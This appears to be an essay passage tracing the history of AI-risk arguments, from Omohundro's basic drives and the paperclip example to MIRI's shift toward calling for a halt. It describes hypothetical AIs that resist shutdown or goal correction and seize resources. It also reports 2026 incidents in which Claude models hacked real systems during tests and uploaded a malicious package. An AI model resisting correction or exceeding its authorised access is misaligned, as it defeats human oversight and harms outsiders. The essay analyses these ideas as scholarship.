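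The thesis is only a claim about which combinations are possible. Yudkowsky himself warned against what he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but the future won't be full of them unless it also wants to bake them. His first example of the fallacy was the argument that people should not build AI because a powerful one could wipe them out. Pessimists therefore also need an argument about motives.

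Yudkowsky's answer began with the variety of possible minds. Two AI designs, he wrote, might be less similar to each other than "you are to a petunia". People in every known culture feel joy, fear and disgust because natural selection can build complicated traits only from genes that nearly everyone shares. If a trait needed ten genes, and only half the population carried each one, just one person in 1,024 would have the whole trait. Nothing similar makes AIs resemble people, or even one another.

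A goal picked at random would probably be a bad one. Suppose a good future depends on ten separate things, such as freedom, variety and the absence of pain, and a random goal has an even chance of including each. Only one goal in 1,024 would include all ten. The real odds could be far worse, because ideas that seem simple, such as "happiness", are hard to spell out.

But nobody knows how to count possible goals, and engineers do not choose them at random. Even if most possible goals are bad for people, it does not follow that most of the goals engineers would produce are bad. Very few possible arrangements of metal are working cars, yet car factories usually produce them. Anyone making the argument must therefore also explain why engineers trying to produce good goals would fail.

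### The chess robot

It also needs a reason to think that missing would be dangerous. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, supplied the best-known one. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AIs of any design would share certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk given the year before, used a robot that wants only to play good chess. Once it is powerful enough, it has reasons to do several things that nobody asked for:

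- It improves its own software, because a better program will play better chess for as long as it exists.
- It removes contradictions from its goals, because they waste resources.
- It protects those goals, because a future self that preferred draughts would play less chess.
- It resists being switched off, because it cannot play chess when it is off.
- It acquires computers, energy and matter, because it can use them to play more and better chess.

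Omohundro illustrated the problem of contradictory preferences with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If the traveller pays $50 for each move to a preferred city, he spends $150 on three moves and ends up where he started. Economists have proved that an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it had a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, and choosing whatever has the highest expected value. Omohundro expected self-improving AIs to move towards acting this way, because they would look for their weaknesses before anyone could exploit them.

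The robot does not need to fear death to resist being switched off. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. Resisting would take up the time of 100 games and has a 20% chance of success. The robot can expect 0.2 × 900 = 180 games if it resists and none if it gives in, so it resists.

Omohundro argued that designers cannot easily block one drive at a time. If they make the robot averse to altering its own code, it may build a second machine without that aversion. He allowed some exceptions to the drive to protect goals. An AI short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use, and one facing an enemy might adopt a real desire for revenge to make its threats believable. He also warned that a carelessly worded goal could lead to "wireheading", a term that comes from experiments in which rats kept pressing a button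 to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. If the robot's goal is to raise the number in its memory that records its wins, it can change the number and stop playing.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood the argument easily, though adults at his lectures had stood up and shouted at him in anger. The argument is simple, but whether an AI would resist being switched off depends on its goal. A robot whose only goal is to win its present game has no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. The theorem about utility functions does not settle the question, because it does not determine what the utility function contains. An AI that values obeying the person at the switch also has a consistent utility function, and would let that person switch it off.

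*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, makes a different criticism, that existing AIs do not seek goals at all. On this view, people define both the game of chess and how the program searches through it, so the goals belong to the people. This is right about chess programs, which choose only among chess moves and have no information about an off switch. But Omohundro's argument applies to systems that can predict the effects of many kinds of action, including actions on themselves. Few systems came close to this in 2018, but AI agents that write programs and use computers now do.

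### Keeping a good goal

An AI that protects whatever goals it has should also protect good ones. Bostrom drew this conclusion in 2003, arguing that someone who plans to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. Yudkowsky compared changing one's own goals to taking a pill that makes murder enjoyable. People who do not want others to die would refuse the pill, even if they could take it.

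The same reasoning would lead an AI to protect a mistaken goal. In *What is Friendly AI?*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI in a car factory whose highest goal is to paint cars green. The people running the factory then decide they want red cars. The AI foresees that with a new goal it would paint fewer cars green, so it resists the change. It would also resist any attempt to make it more open to correction. An early AI would probably fail to stop its programmers, but a later one might succeed.

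Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its goals, as it is about facts. If a programmer types "the sky is blue", a sensible AI treats the words as evidence rather than an unchangeable truth, because the programmer probably knows, and it changes its mind if the programmer adds that the sky is dark at night. An AI could likewise treat "paint the cars green" as evidence of what people want, so the order for red paint would be useful information rather than a threat.

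This leaves a deeper problem, because something still has to determine what counts as evidence about the goal. If the AI's real aim is to satisfy its programmers, for example, it might alter their brains until everything satisfies them. Yudkowsky used a similar example in 2006. The content of the goal should be easy to correct, but the AI's willingness to accept honest correction has to survive every change it makes to itself.

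Self-improvement makes this harder because an AI can damage its goals by accident. Suppose each change to its code carries a 0.1% risk of doing so. After 1,000 changes, the chance that the goals are still intact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. After 10,000, it is less than one in 20,000. Yudkowsky therefore wanted an AI to check its changes by mathematical proof, which a computer can verify as reliably over ten billion steps as over ten. Engineers already did something similar for chips with 155 million transistors, which they cannot repair once customers have them.

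The builders of an unfriendly AI need none of this. The AI may try to preserve its goals, but if it fails, it only ends up with a different goal that is also bad for people. A team that ignores the problem can therefore move faster. Yudkowsky had also noted in 2001 that faster computers make AI easier to build, because brute force can replace understanding, but do not make it easier to give an AI good goals.

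Yet in 2001 he expected the extra work to be small compared with building the AI itself. He thought AI would be unfriendly by default only in the sense that a file is unsaved by default, until someone takes the simple but necessary step of saving it. The Alignment Forum entry is much more pessimistic. It calls Friendliness a narrow target that makes the whole problem "significantly harder", and says that most approaches to general AI cannot lead to it. The later writers believed that even people who tried hard would probably fail. An explanation of why AIs would not be good automatically supports the milder claim, but the stronger one also needs evidence about how often serious attempts fail.

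### Park benches, a calculator and paperclips

The standard illustration of an unfriendly AI changed over five years as the argument developed. In his comment for the 1998 exchange, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn all the matter in the universe into park benches. He used it to argue that a clever machine need not "revolt" and adopt a worthier purpose. But he added that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine, and he expected a superintelligence to share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. The example illustrates orthogonality and goal stability without implying that such a result is likely.

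*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an example of how a mistake in setting goals could make an AI deadly. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom described the error as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. People want answers because answers are useful to them, but the machine was given only the instruction, without that reason. The example also anticipates Omohundro's 2008 point about resources, since the machine kills people only because it can use their atoms. Even so, Bostrom put badly programmed superintelligence fourth on his rough ranking of sudden ways humanity could end, below nanotechnology weapons, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in.

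Yudkowsky had a nearly identical example in *Creating Friendly AI*, with the Riemann Hypothesis as the AI's task, but he used it for a more hopeful purpose. He had an imaginary sceptic raise it against a one-paragraph definition of Friendliness. He replied that everyone in the audience sees at once that the machine has done something terrible, so everyone has the understanding that the AI lacks. If programmers could give an AI that understanding, the problem would disappear.

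Bostrom's 2003 paper introduced the paperclip example in two passages. In one, a superintelligence wants to make as many paperclips as possible and resists "with all its might" any attempt to change this goal. In the other, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing a goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. An AI solving a mathematical problem might stop once it had the answer, but one making paperclips could always make more. The example also combines the elements of earlier ones: a pointless goal, a mistake by decent people, a need for matter and a refusal to be corrected. The paper still concludes that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers.

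People in the field disagree about where the paperclip example came from and what it means. An early version of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* credited Bostrom's paper, while later versions credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky and finally a message from Yudkowsky to the Extropian list. Many readers take the example as a warning to be careful what you ask for. Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI whose makers gave it a different goal, but which ended up pursuing tiny shapes that happened to resemble paperclips because of how its mind was formed. Bostrom's phrase about a mistake in the goal system fits both readings, but better instructions would prevent only the first kind of failure.

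### Would it compete with us? Would engineers really miss?

Michael Nielsen had questioned the danger on different grounds in 1998. He thought that superintelligent machines might not want to dominate people, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. The machines might also occupy a niche that people hardly use. He compared this to humans and bacteria, which could each be called the dominant species on Earth but mostly leave each other alone. People and the *Penicillium* fungus could even be said to make use of each other.

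Omohundro's argument weakens this reply, because an AI that acquires matter and energy can crowd people out without trying to rule them. The comparison with bacteria is also too optimistic. Bacteria do well beside humans because they are tiny, numerous and hard to remove, but many larger animals have lost their habitats to people who weren't hostile to them. Nielsen's suggestion remains plausible for an AI with modest needs, but much less so for one whose goal has no upper limit.

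Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, took the danger seriously but thought he could avoid it. In 2001 he proposed training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then making human happiness the reward that drives more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky answered with a story, which he admitted might be apocryphal, about an army neural network. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 50 of empty forest, and it correctly sorted another 100 that they had kept back. In the army's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine rewarded for smiles might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

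In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of being more concerned with "dramatic effect than with truth". Hibbard's proposal relied on reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns to seek rewards, but Yudkowsky had attacked one old type of neural network. Hibbard also found it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to rebuild the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a happy person. Yudkowsky complained that anyone can escape an objection by appealing to some other, unspecified algorithm.

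Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell the difference, but that might not change what it pursued, which would depend on which of the two its reward responded to. Hibbard originally wanted to set this permanently while the machine was still simple. In a later version, people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. This is an improvement because mistakes would no longer be permanent, but a powerful machine might learn to produce the expressions of agreement without the happiness.

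Hibbard also had a political objection. In a 2003 critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, he argued that they left key terms undefined and relied too much on researchers' good intentions. He wanted public regulation, which Yudkowsky had marked with a minus sign in the list of policies in *Creating Friendly AI*. Hibbard had found a real gap, because even a perfect method for giving an AI good goals would not help if the people in charge chose bad ones.

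The sharpest criticism of the view that AI would be unfriendly by default came from Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who had worked with the Singularity Institute. In 2001 he had praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, in a comment printed at the front of the book. In a 2010 blog post, he argued against what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built an advanced AI without a proof of its Friendliness would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that a mind picked at random would probably not be kind to people, but he argued that developers would not pick one at random. They would design an AI with human values in view, teach it among people, and learn from early versions that were too weak to do much harm. He did not dismiss the risk, but he could find no careful argument that disaster was nearly certain.

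Goertzel's objection refutes any argument that infers what the AI we build will be like simply from what most possible minds are like. It is weaker against the worry behind the tank story, in which the researchers had a clear purpose, checked their work on new examples and still got the wrong result. His plan to learn from early versions also depends on a soft takeoff, and on weak AIs failing in the same ways as strong ones. An AI that paints cars well because it is still under its programmers' control might behave differently later. In 2010, neither side had the evidence it needed about what happens when developers try to give a capable AI good values.

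### From "Friendly" to "aligned"

By the time such evidence appeared, "AI alignment" had replaced "Friendly AI" as the usual term in research, a shift the Alignment Forum entry dates to around 2015. The old term was awkward because its capital letter can't be heard in speech and because it suggests the human warmth that Yudkowsky had warned readers not to expect.

"Friendly" meant that an AI was good for humanity, while "aligned" means that it matches someone's intentions or values, and doesn't specify whose. Bostrom warned in 2003 that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves. Such an AI would not be Friendly, but it could be perfectly aligned with its makers. The new word therefore makes it easier to discuss the technical problem separately from Hibbard's political one, but also easier to forget the political one.

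The definition also no longer requires good goals to survive self-improvement. Friendly AI was supposed to be a superintelligence, or something that could become one. Researchers now call a chatbot misaligned if it flatters its users or cheats on a programming test. They can measure this behavior, but it does not make the chatbot an unfriendly AI in the old sense.

### The old claim and the models of 2026

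Evidence about today's models therefore bears on only some steps of the old argument. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After they trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice and acting are quite different tasks. Training models on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

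This favours Goertzel. Language models learn from human writing, so they begin with a detailed picture of what people value, and developers do not have to aim blindly at a tiny target. Yudkowsky hoped in 2001 for an AI that could understand the purpose behind an instruction, and this kind of training seems to partly achieve that. The result is still consistent with orthogonality, because if different training makes equally capable models behave better or worse, their intelligence does not determine their behaviour.

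Another experiment resembles the tank story. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but it did no better in separate audits. Developers evidently do have to make an effort, and an obvious approach can produce a model that only looks better. This supports the milder version of the default claim, but it does not show that careful developers will usually fail, since the other methods in the same study worked better.

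*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

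The models showed no hostility and harmed outsiders while doing something else, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected an unfriendly AI to do. But the incidents are weak evidence for Omohundro's drives. His robot breaks into computers to get better at chess, whereas these models had been asked to attack computers and attacked the wrong ones. Stronger evidence would be a model with a harmless task, such as sorting invoices, that broke into other machines to get more computing power or to avoid being replaced.

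Neither study tested goal stability, because people, not the models, carried out the training. Companies that already use AI to help build its successors could begin to test it by letting a model choose the training for the next one, repeating this for many generations without correcting the results, and checking whether the last model still behaves like the first.

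## How did the singularity turn from a hope into a threat?

In the 1990s, before he began warning people about AI, Yudkowsky wanted someone to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He still wanted this for years after he had accepted that it might kill everyone. Other early writers also felt both hope and fear. They often agreed that the singularity was dangerous but disagreed about whether that was a reason to slow down.

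### Vinge's fears

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after," he wrote, "the human era will be ended." He then asked whether anyone could avoid this or steer events so that people survived.

Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity if it was possible. Every advance in automation brings economic, military and even artistic advantages, so a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would be true even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

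Vinge also doubted that people could control the new minds. Drexler had suggested confining them and examining their results before using those results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to plan for every half-minute of the masters' thinking, and could eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge argued that strict rules built into a machine would make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them.

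Vinge wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad". Humanity might become extinct, and he thought even that might not be the scariest possibility. Superhuman minds might use minds of human ability for many purposes, as people use animals. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital.

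Vinge's best case was also unsettling. In *Technological Singularity*, a revised version of the paper, Vinge (1993) hoped that humans would become their own successors, treat unaltered humans kindly, and live as long as the universe lasted. But after a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a looping tape, while one that did grow might feel little sympathy for the person it had once been.

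Vinge still thought people could influence what happened, because small actions can have large effects. He admitted that people might not know which small action was the right one. Yudkowsky eventually decided that the right one was choosing the first superintelligence's goals.

### Mind children

Moravec and Minsky accepted that machines would replace people but described the machines as humanity's children. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected people to benefit for a time from the machines' work and then fade away like aged parents. In a 1994 *Scientific American* article, Minsky wrote that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

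Comparing the machines to children makes extinction seem less like a defeat. Parents expect to die before their children, and many find comfort in what their children will go on to do. But that comfort depends on the machines caring about something worthwhile. If they only made paperclips, they would be our descendants in the sense that people had built them, but few people would be proud of them.

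### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky's early position was close to this. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropian list and said it included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

In 2008 he wrote a series of posts about his past mistakes. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), reconstructs his argument of 1997:

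1. Life either has a meaning or does not.
2. If it has none, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility cannot affect what people should do.
3. If it has one, people have argued about it for so long that they probably need a superintelligence to find it.
4. People should therefore build a superintelligence.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that life has a meaning. If it does, building a superintelligence is worth 100 and not building one is worth 10. If it does not, both are worth nothing. The expected values are 50 and 5, so people should build it. If the chance of a meaning is only 1%, the expected values fall to 1 and 0.1, but building it still has the higher expected value.

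The calculation omits the possibility that a superintelligence finds out what is right and does something else. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that understood what was right would have to do it, an assumption that contradicts the orthogonality thesis. He used the same reasoning to answer the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the objection had no force.

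In 1997 or 1998, some of Yudkowsky's fellow technology enthusiasts thought it would be easy to defend against weapons made by nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. They talked of impregnable walls of diamond-like material, but Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. According to *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), this was when he first noticed that humanity might not survive. He concluded that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, so he carried on with the same plan, with another reason to hurry.

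Yudkowsky then lost confidence that a superintelligence would spare people. On September 7, 1998, the second day of the Extropians' discussion of Vinge, he wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that he was still sure superintelligent minds would be ethical. But he was no longer sure that being ethical "precludes taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it.

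This did not change what he wanted people to do. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity would be much the same whether the relevant probabilities were 0% or 90%. He noted that every earlier generation had died, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He accepted the danger because he still assumed that whatever replaced people would be better than they were. He changed his policy four years later.

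### The Singularitarians

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". An earlier definition required only that a person promote the idea that a singularity would happen. Kurzweil later used the word more loosely in *The Singularity Is Near*, for someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

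A Singularitarian also had to want the singularity for everyone. This ruled out anyone who hoped to be the first to upload her mind to a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind, but someone who expected the singularity to exterminate humanity could still qualify if she accepted that it would kill her too.

Hope accounted for most of the singularity's appeal. Yudkowsky noted that 150,000 people died every day and believed a superintelligence might permanently end death, poverty and cruelty. He wanted his four grandparents to live to see it.

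In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky explained how to reach the singularity. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These dates were deadlines for building it before nanotechnology arrived, not forecasts. Volunteers would write the core software in public, as they had written Linux, and companies would pay for improvements because the AI would help their programmers. He hoped politicians would not interfere. If American laws became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or even China.

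The plan also called for a nonprofit organisation, and in July 2000 Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute. The institute soon dropped the idea of public development in favour of a small private team. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its original purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But Yudkowsky still treated friendliness as a precaution that a fast-moving project could take along the way.

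### Joy's remedy

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had read Kurzweil and Moravec and found their predictions plausible, which alarmed him. He was most afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might be able to copy themselves. Small groups might be able to misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities.

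Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He also wanted inspections and an ethical oath for scientists. His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by an international treaty. The precedent also supports his critics, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

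Yudkowsky gives his reasons for rejecting such bans in his *Principles*, which he first published three months before Joy's essay and revised in April 2001. He does not mention Joy there. His main example is nanotechnology, which he feared more than AI and expected to lead to a short worldwide war, but he opposed any ban on developing it.

His practical objection, like Vinge's, was that if democracies stopped developing a technology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He compared this to refusing to build nuclear weapons during the Second World War, which could have handed victory to Hitler. He did support efforts to stop such weapons from spreading once they existed.

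He also worried about what a campaign for a ban would do to the small group of people who took these technologies seriously. Some of them thought nanotechnology would save the world and AI would destroy it, and others thought the opposite. If each side tried to ban the other's technology, both would lose. A law against nanotechnology would also encourage politicians to regulate AI. Finally, he did not trust anyone to know which technologies were safe to give up, since nanotechnology might be needed to build the computers that AI required.

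The objection about rogue states is strong when a small group can do the work in secret, as Yudkowsky expected with AI. The other objections are weaker. A quarrel among futurists matters little if the technology could kill everyone, and those who fear encouraging AI regulation assume that regulating AI would be bad.

Yudkowsky added that more people would die if superintelligence were delayed. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die in a year, or 0.9% of the roughly six billion alive in 2000. Even if a good superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The argument for hurrying therefore works only if more time would make the superintelligence hardly any safer. In 2000, Yudkowsky had not yet concluded that more time would make it safer.

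Bostrom took a position between Joy's and Yudkowsky's in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He argued that people have learned to manage dangers by trial and error, but the disasters they learned from were small compared with human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it. Apart from a comet or asteroid impact, there was probably no significant risk of extinction before the middle of the twentieth century.

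Bostrom thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial value, but could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He thought they should slow dangerous ones and speed up protective ones. He wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology because superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not help them survive superintelligence. Yudkowsky's plan had called for the same order, though Bostrom gave more weight to making the superintelligence safe.

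### Yudkowsky changes his mind

The decisive change came from a science fiction story that Yudkowsky was trying to write. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls inventing an unthinking physical effect that forced certain outcomes. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three steer the future towards a narrow range of possibilities. None of them has to steer towards anything good, so he accepted what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis.

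He then re-examined the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In 1998 he had been prepared to die for something greater than humanity. He now saw that his design would have put nothing of value in humanity's place, so he lost the consolation that the mind-children view had offered.

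In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002, when he decided that he had to stop and say he did not yet know how to build an AI safely. He had previously argued that going ahead was the best option available, but he now thought that even the best option could kill everyone.

The date rests mostly on memory. Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. One reader thought most of it had happened about a year earlier. When Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he kept the statement that humanity's best chance lay in creating the singularity "as fast as possible", so he probably gave up that policy after then. The 1998 message also shows that he knew about the danger long before 2002 but did not act on it for years.

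The change came from the idea that the singularity could be either the best or the worst event in history, depending on the goals of the first superintelligence. If every superintelligence would do what is right, people would only have to decide how soon to build one. But a superintelligence's goals may depend on its builders, and in that case a project that finishes early with the wrong goals would destroy everything the singularity was supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky still hoped to end death and poverty, but he came to believe that people would lose the chance by hurrying.

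This left him with a difficult problem, because one careful project cannot slow down its rivals. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, raised it in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg thought that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that solved Friendliness before building one would probably lose the race.

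Suppose a team's rivals would never build a safe AI. If the team hurries, it has a 50% chance of being first and a 10% chance that its AI is safe, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. If it spends another ten years on safety, its AI might have a 50% chance of being safe, but the team might have only a 5% chance of being first, so the chance of a good outcome falls to 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%. Legg was right to object that caution by one team can make things worse. But the chance of disaster is at least 95% either way, which was Yudkowsky's reason for refusing to judge a project by comparing it with its rivals. Neither choice is acceptable unless the rivals slow down too.

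### The Summits and the new name

At first the institute did not try to slow anyone down. From 2006 it presented itself to the public mainly through the Singularity Summit, which it founded with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first summit was a free one-day event at Stanford, which 1,300 people attended according to the encyclopedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011). The institute's press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), described the singularity as "a hypothesized creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates", a definition that combined Vinge's idea with Kurzweil's. Kurzweil gave the keynote, but the speakers also included Bostrom and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who had argued for limits on technologies that would change human nature.

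Reason (2007) reported in its coverage of the second Summit that the institute's chief goal was to ensure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. But the Summits covered a much wider range of topics. Forbes (2009) reported that the speakers at the fourth Summit, in New York, included an expert on ageing, and that more than 800 people attended and a weekend ticket cost $498. A fan's *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes talks on mice that regenerate tissue and on living past 100.

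This mixture brought in money and famous speakers but also obscured what the institute believed. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, for example, the journalist John Horgan recalls that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

The Summits also helped people who wanted to build AI. Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, and he and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis used the occasion to meet Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. In 2008, the institute had helped start OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project to build general AI. Yudkowsky's decision to stop had not yet become a rule for the whole organisation.

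Its official purpose changed more gradually, as the entries in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* show.

| From | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007 | Develop safe, stable and self-modifying general AI |
| 2010 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, support a research community, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
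| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and build one only "as necessary" |

The institute's whole purpose in 2000 was to build an AI, but by 2013 it saw doing so as only a last resort. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarized its case for concern in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the institute's aim simply as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

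Singularity University, a separate organisation that ran courses on new technology, bought the Summit in December 2012. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). Researchers had also said they would feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". When it opened its new website in February, MIRI (2013) said its focus had recently shifted away from "movement-building".

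Yudkowsky wrote on his website that the word "Singularity" had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and that the kind he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. He told readers to forget the word and explained the issue with Good's "intelligence explosion" instead.

### Asking everyone to stop

For the next decade MIRI worked mainly on the mathematics of how a safe AI might reason. In 2018 it began keeping much of its research private by default. AI advanced faster than this research, and in 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to developing more advanced AI. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It set up a team to study how governments could control AI.

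In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that countries should agree to stop trying to build one. MIRI, which had been founded to create superintelligence, was now campaigning for countries to relinquish it.

Yudkowsky and Soares still had to answer Yudkowsky's old objection that a ban would only hand the technology to rogue states. They proposed an international agreement covering every country, with inspections and, if necessary, force against data centres that broke the rules. Such an agreement was easier to imagine than in 2000, when Yudkowsky expected a small team to write a seed AI and run it on rented computers, which inspectors would hardly have noticed. By 2025, companies were training the most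 capable models in enormous data centres, using chips that only a few factories could make.

This makes a ban easier to enforce, but perhaps only for a time. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, inspectors will have to keep lowering that limit, until they are looking for projects as small as the one Yudkowsky planned in 2000.

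## Do the two ideas add up to an argument for catastrophe?

Yudkowsky and Soares would let governments use force against data centres because they think a superintelligence would kill everyone. That belief combines the two ideas. An intelligence explosion would make an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, and unfriendly goals would give it a reason to. Either could be true without the other, so each needs its own argument.

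### The argument in five premises

Two texts from the Singularity Institute contain the fullest early versions. One is Yudkowsky's chapter for the book Bostrom co-edited, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The other is *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote for an academic collection on the singularity. Together they support an argument with five premises:

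1. People will build human-level AI.
2. Human-level AI will soon lead to superintelligence.
3. The first superintelligence will be able to outmatch everyone else.
4. Its goals will be unfriendly unless people solve a hard problem first.
5. Once it is powerful, nobody will be able to correct it.

If all five are true, the first superintelligence will be a catastrophe unless somebody solves the hard problem in time. Anyone who predicts catastrophe outright must also claim that nobody will solve it in time. Yudkowsky and colleagues declined to make that claim in 2010. They did not think it was their job to predict whether things would go well or badly, because they could do nothing about an outcome that was already fixed.

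Muehlhauser and Salamon were also cautious, arguing that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there was a good chance vastly superhuman AI would follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. They supported the second and third claims by listing the advantages of a digital mind, which can move to faster hardware, edit its own code and copy itself. For example, a company that trains one AI chemist can run as many copies as its computers allow, without training each one separately.

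Yudkowsky said more about how one AI could outmatch everyone. He described a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first passes some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. His precedent was humans, who are barely ahead of chimpanzees in evolutionary terms but ended up with all the technology. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Yudkowsky expected it to use that time to find a quick way to rearrange the physical world, so it would not need robot armies. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but it can use your atoms for something else.

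The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out the size of the lead. Humans and chimpanzees had evolved separately for millions of years, and chimpanzees could not copy human inventions. An AI company might be only three months ahead of its rivals. If AI doubles in capability every year, a three-month lead makes the company's AI about 1.2 times as capable as the next best. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as capable. The third premise therefore depends on a fast takeoff when rivals are close behind.

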